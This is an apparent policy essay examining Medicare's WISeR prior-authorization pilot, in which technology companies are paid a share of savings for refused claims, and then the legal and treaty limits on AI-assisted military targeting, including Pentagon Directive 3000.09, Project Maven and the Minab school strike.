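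On January 1, 2026, CMS launched the pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one technology company in each state. It covers mostly elective treatments, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for arthritis, and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS has postponed two others. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) found that about 207,500 people in the six states, roughly 3 per cent of traditional Medicare patients there, had at least one of the planned treatments in 2024.

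DLA Piper's *CMS launches WISeR Model* (2026) explains that the pilot, which CMS calls voluntary, is voluntary only for the technology companies. A doctor can ask for approval beforehand, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Either way, the company decides whether the treatment meets Medicare's criteria.

Medicare's regional contractors still formally pay or refuse the claims. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concludes in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the technology companies, because the contractors must follow the companies' determinations.

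### What a refusal is worth

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the companies' share of savings at 25 per cent, rather than the 20 per cent that an outside consultant had suggested. For each refusal that qualifies, the company receives

benchmark × (1 − discount) × 0.25 × quality multiplier.

The benchmark is Medicare's average spending on the treatment in that area. The discount is the share of claims for it that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, so the company isn't paid for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier, which reflects measures such as accuracy and speed, is 100, 95 or 90 per cent.

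For a treatment with a benchmark of $5,000 and a discount of 10 per cent, a company with the top quality score earns

$5,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 × 1 = $1,125.

With the lowest quality score, a company still earns $1,012.50 per refusal. A company with 10,000 such refusals would lose about $1.1 million if its score fell from the highest to the lowest, but it could make up the loss with 1,112 more refusals.

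The guide contains stronger safeguards than the multiplier. A company loses its fee if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the company approves it, or if a later appeal succeeds. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and the company pays for each review. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* adds that CMS will audit decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company for poor performance.

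How well this works depends on how many doctors challenge a refusal. Suppose a second review costs the company $100 and every doctor who resubmits after a wrongful refusal succeeds. Leaving aside audits, the company would still profit on average from wrongful refusals unless about 92 per cent of the doctors wrongly refused resubmitted.

Appeals offer less protection because a doctor can appeal only after providing the treatment and having the claim refused. The doctor must first warn the patient that Medicare may not pay. If the patient then declines the treatment, there is no claim to appeal and the company keeps its fee.

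The companies also help to decide which doctors are exempt from review. CMS planned exemptions from July 2026 for doctors who submit at least ten requests and have 90 per cent or more approved. The companies can lower that threshold but not raise it. A doctor with exactly ten requests qualifies after one refusal but not after two. The company earns no fees from an exempt doctor, so auditors should look closely at refusals that leave a doctor just below the threshold.

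### The clinician's review

A clinician must review every refusal. Virtix Health handles requests in Washington, and its *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* explains that the company's AI can approve a request but can't refuse one. This division is sensible because mistaken approvals cost Medicare money, but patients can be left in pain when a request is wrongly refused. However, the company that employs the clinician is paid only if she refuses.

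The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which obtained CMS records through a lawsuit, reports that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix refused more than it approved. If these clinicians spent 15 minutes on each refusal, 20,000 refusals would take 5,000 hours, or about ten clinicians working full-time for the whole period. Two full-time clinicians would have had about three minutes for each. CMS could help settle whether the review is nominal by publishing the number of clinicians and how often they overrule the software.

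### Waste and the effect on treatment

In the official Federal Register notice (2025), CMS supports its case for the pilot with an estimate that waste accounts for 25 per cent of American health spending. In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency also argues that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection, and that some providers abuse Medicare by performing expensive procedures on patients who may not benefit. It adds that the pilot applies existing coverage criteria and excludes emergency care.

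Medicare spending on skin substitutes rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024. KFF attributes most of the increase to prices, which prior authorization does not control. On the day the pilot began, CMS introduced a flat national rate for skin substitutes, which it expected to cut spending on them by nearly 90 per cent. Spending on the pilot's other treatments had grown by only 6.6 per cent in five years, more slowly than Part B as a whole.

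The pilot seems to have reduced treatment. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA* that compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Steroid injections fell by about 15 per cent relative to other states, and the other targeted treatments fell by about 20 per cent. Treatments that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop.

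The study does not show whether the missing treatments would have been wasteful. The effect also faded in the second quarter. Doctors may have learned how to document their requests, or the early backlog may have postponed treatments that patients received later. If postponement explains much of the drop, results from the first six months will overstate both the savings and the amount of care patients permanently lost.

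### Delays in the first months

CMS expected decisions within three days, but according to EFF, one request waited 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) describes other letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, and Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. CMS also questioned Virtix's pattern of refusals and threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer, in Ohio, because its online portal was late.

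About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. The rushed start therefore produced some automatic approvals as well as delays. Genzeon accepted responsibility for its backlog, while Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews.

Virtix says its average response time fell from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 days by the eleventh week. But in an April survey by Washington's hospital association, hospitals said approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. Both accounts could be accurate if hospitals were describing cases from the pilot's first weeks, or if they had to resubmit requests, because each resubmission starts a new response time.

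The hospitals' figures are better evidence of how long patients waited. They don't show how many patients lost treatment they needed, and neither do CMS's letters. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited, but their comments can't show how common this was.

### Attempts to stop the pilot

GAO decided in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that its notice was only guidance and that its voluntary models did not change anyone's rights. GAO answered that doctors in the six states had no real choice, and that a new decision-maker with a financial stake in refusing claims could affect their outcome.

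GAO's finding did not suspend the pilot. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the vote followed party lines. The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee, however, has twice approved a ban on funding the pilot. Congress dropped the first ban from its final spending law, and the second stalled with the bill that contained it. A temporary spending law keeps the pilot running until December 11, 2026, and opponents may try again in its replacement.

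EFF's lawsuit has made the pilot more transparent, but it seeks records and doesn't ask the court to end the program.

### What would count as creep

CMS announced the pilot's states, treatments and payment method before it began, so it was a deliberate expansion. The dispute is over whether CMS could put the pilot into effect without first submitting it to Congress. Scope creep would begin if the pilot grew past those published limits without another publicly announced decision.

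The pilot is most likely to expand through its list of treatments, which CMS can revise by notifying the companies in writing. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF suggests possible additions, including cancer treatment, MRI scans, air ambulances and drugs without published coverage criteria. Some of these would exceed the limits CMS used to justify the pilot, which was supposed to cover only treatments with public criteria and exclude any that would be dangerous to delay. The pilot's two-day process for urgent requests would be too slow for a patient waiting for an air ambulance.

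CMS has also said that it may add more companies and regions, but that warning doesn't count as approval of any particular extension. Even if CMS added one state or treatment at a time, it would have to compare the proposed total with the original six states and short list of treatments, and publish its reasons for the whole increase.

Weaker review would be harder to notice, because a company could double its clinicians' caseload or let them sign refusals in batches without changing CMS's list of states and treatments. CMS could watch for this by requiring each company to report how long its clinicians spend on a refusal, and by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody resubmitted or appealed.

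## Legal limits on automated targeting

While courts and regulators can usually demand records from employers and insurers, armed forces mostly judge their own attacks, often in secret. No treaty deals specifically with software that selects targets. The United States has a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, but it largely does not apply to programs that only propose targets.

### What an attacker must do

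The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the fullest statement of the rules. The United States has not ratified it but accepts its three basic duties on attacks as binding customary law.

Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at fighters, military objects, and civilians who are taking part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose methods that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

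Suppose software correctly identifies a warehouse as a rocket store, but a month later the enemy has moved the rockets out and traders have turned the building into a market. The warehouse was a lawful target when the software flagged it but no longer is, so somebody has to check again before the strike. Software also can't settle proportionality by counting deaths. It may estimate that a bomb would kill eight civilians nearby, but the law gives no formula for weighing their deaths against the military advantage of destroying the rockets.

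These duties fall on people because the law applies to whoever plans, decides on or carries out an attack. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual likewise states that the rules bind persons, not weapons. A court can question commanders about what they knew and punish them, which it cannot do with a program.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than frightened or vengeful soldiers do. If he is right, a careful commander might have good reason to use one, but would still have a duty to know that it worked against the enemy and in the setting where it would be used.

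### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. Both versions require these weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither defines "appropriate".

The phrase does not require a person to approve each shot, though even some senior officers have thought it does. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". A commander may exercise the judgement earlier, when deciding where, when and against which targets to activate the weapon.

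The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack its own targets after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must confirm, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use.

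The table applies these rules to five examples.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Is senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Missile that homes in on one tank an operator chose | Yes | No, it is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship from incoming missiles | Yes | No, it is local defence |
| Software that ranks buildings for an officer to approve | Only if it is part of a weapon system | No |
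| Landmine | No | No |

The local defence exemption from senior review covers supervised weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. The exemption makes sense when a missile is seconds away. But it would probably also cover Patriot's automatic mode, in which the system shot down a friendly F-18, so a weapon's riskiest setting can be exempt from review because it acts so fast.

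The 2023 version added limits on the area in which a weapon may complete an attack, but it also added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both versions let the deputy secretary waive senior review for an urgent military need. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) did not let a waiver cover the legal review. The 2023 version omits that exception, though it separately requires the armed services to review the legality of their weapons.

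### A rule against gradual change

One clause in the 2023 directive comes close to a rule against scope creep. It requires new approval for a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the senior officials' original approval no longer covers it.

The comparison is with the version the officials approved, not last month's version, much like the limit on the total increase in an insurer's wrongful denials. If the officials approved a drone that targets tanks in open desert, a version that targets cars in a city would need new approval, even if it resulted from a series of small changes.

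The armed services decide which changes to submit for senior review, however, and outsiders can't check their choices. DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials said that AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's guidelines. Those guidelines are broader than the directive, so the finding does not prove that anyone skipped a senior review.

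The directive also has gaps that better compliance would not close. An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit" any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones. Because it is department policy, not a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. That month, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed revision might shorten testing or weaken human judgement (Gallego, 2026). The deadline was September 3, but no new version appears to be public.

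### Software that only proposes targets

Project Maven's targeting software is not itself a missile or a drone, so the Pentagon could treat it as either a separate information system or part of a weapon. If it is a separate system, a clause added in 2023 excludes it from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". If it is part of a weapon, the general rules on design and testing apply, but the weapon counts as semi-autonomous because a person approves each strike, and it needs no senior review.

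The US directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly allows software to identify possible targets, alert an operator to them, rank those already selected and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over the choice of target. An officer who clicks "accept" every few seconds formally has that control, and the directive sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload to ensure that it is more than a formality. Software like Israel's Lavender, which proposed people as targets for officers to approve, would fit this definition if the United States used it.

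CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials apply the definition too narrowly, covering the drone or munition but not the software that commands it. The 2023 glossary partly supports this. In 2012 "target selection" meant the "determination" that someone or something was to be attacked, but it now means the "identification" of a target for attack, which sounds more like what software does.

CSIS proposes covering any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would better cover a future program that directs a swarm of drones by itself, but it would not clearly cover Maven, because a single click of approval counts as human intervention. To cover software that proposes targets, a new directive would have to apply whenever a program's output has enough influence on the decision to strike, and define how much is enough. Employment law has had the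 same difficulty with words such as "primarily" and "substantially".

There is a case for leaving this software out, because a digital map that shows a tank's position also affects who gets attacked, and sending every map update to three senior officials would be impractical. A narrower rule could cover only programs that recommend particular people or places for attack, and could require tests of how often their recommendations are wrong and how often reviewers catch the errors.

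### Talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons since November 2013, when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons put the subject on their agenda. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a formal group of experts first met in 2017. In 2019 the group adopted 11 non-binding principles, including that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

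In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't adequately predict. The treaty would limit other autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration and scale of use, and would require that people supervise them and be able to intervene in time. A supervised gun could still shoot down missiles at sea, but the treaty would ban using an autonomous drone to search a town for men who looked like fighters and attack them.

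More than 100 countries want some kind of new law on autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Russia has long argued that existing law is enough. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

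The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. At its review conference in Geneva, which ended on November 21, 2026, the members agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both Russia and the United States.

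The experts now have until 2028 to write a text. They have yet to settle whether it will be legally binding, what human control it will require and which weapons it will cover. The choice of weapons could decide the other two questions, since governments still share no definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In 2018, China proposed a definition that included only weapons nobody could switch off once they had started. A country could support a ban on those and give up almost nothing. Even a strong treaty might leave out software that proposes targets, because the talks have focused on weapons that attack without a person's approval.

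### What the United States and China said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

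An unwritten understanding can be useful, and two governments that distrust each other may find it easier to reach than a written one. But "involved" could mean that an officer investigates each target or that he switches on a machine in the morning. Without a text, neither country can show that the other has broken the agreement. Two years earlier, the White House had published President Biden's agreement with Xi that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not binding and ran only a sentence or two, but anyone could quote it.

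### The landmine treaty

Governments have once before banned a weapon because of how it is triggered, in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits mines that explode because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The treaty still allows a soldier to lie in wait and set off a similar explosive himself. It therefore bans replacing a person's decision with a tripwire or pressure plate, which can't distinguish a soldier from a child.

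The treaty banning anti-personnel mines was negotiated after countries failed to reach consensus on a ban. In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened their rules on mines but would not ban them. Canada then invited willing countries to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and they finished within about 14 months. The countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, though the United States, Russia and China might well stay out, as all three did with mines.

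More than 160 countries eventually joined the treaty, and members have destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. The Landmine Monitor, an annual count linked to the campaign for the ban, recorded about 9,000 casualties in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The treaty can't explain the whole decline, because some wars ended in those years and the count includes other explosives left over from fighting. The treaty also seems to have influenced some countries that never joined. The United States, for example, hardly used such mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War.

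The decline did not last. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine since 2022, and the Monitor's count for 2024 was again above 6,000. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, saying they need mines to deter or slow a Russian invasion. The treaty doesn't allow Ukraine to withdraw during a war, so Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty has no procedure for that.

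These withdrawals suggest that a ban on delegating lethal decisions holds best while its members feel safe. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify, because an inspector can see a mine's pressure plate, but a software update can let a drone attack without a person's approval while leaving its hardware unchanged. The five countries still had to announce their decision publicly and wait six months, which made each government defend the change before it took effect. That is more than the Pentagon's directive requires.

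### The Minab school strike

A strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. At least 123 children died, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026). *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that the Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026).

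Explanations of the strike therefore come from unnamed officials speaking to journalists. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, summarises the American reports. Years earlier, American intelligence had listed the site as military. By 2018 commercial satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The officials also said that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

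Palantir, which makes the software, responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. It also said there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). CCTV noted in September that the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, although some Pentagon staff reportedly knew of it within hours.

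Palantir's answer and the officials' account could both be true. A program can display an old record accurately while the people using it wrongly assume that the date has been checked. If that happened, staff had come to expect Maven to verify intelligence, although nobody had assigned it that function. This would be scope creep, but the inquiry is unpublished, and bad records have led to mistaken strikes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA relied on outdated maps.

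### Who answers for an approved mistake

If the officials' account is right and an officer approved the school as a target after Maven presented it, Directive 3000.09 would not assign responsibility, because a person selected the target. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. That statement does not establish who in the chain should have caught the mistake.

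The duty to take precautions is a better guide. It requires those who planned the attack, as well as the officer who approved it, to do everything feasible to verify the target. Looking at a recent satellite picture was surely feasible for a fixed site that had been on file for years. Such checks should have been possible even though the military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If each check takes 20 minutes, 1,000 checks take about 333 hours, or the work of 42 analysts in one eight-hour shift, and an army that plans an opening attack in advance can find that many. If commanders chose a pace that left no time for checking, they share responsibility with the officer who approved the strike.

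A state that breaches this duty is legally responsible and can be required to pay compensation, but victims have few ways to enforce that against the United States. Criminal punishment is even less likely, because deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime but an honest mistake, even a careless one, generally is not.

The 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, shows how investigations of mistaken strikes tend to end. An aircraft crew mistook the hospital, run by Médecins Sans Frontières, for a building the Taliban had seized, and killed 42 people. The military's investigation found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the laws of war. The military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, on the grounds that none of them had meant to hit a hospital.

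Military law can also punish negligence as dereliction of duty, but prosecutors must show that the accused had a particular duty and knew or should have known of it. At Minab, the 2019 analysts could say they had recorded the change, the officer could say he trusted the system, and Palantir could say the data was not its responsibility. The revised directive could close part of this gap by requiring a designated officer to confirm, before each strike on a fixed site, when a person last checked the building's use.
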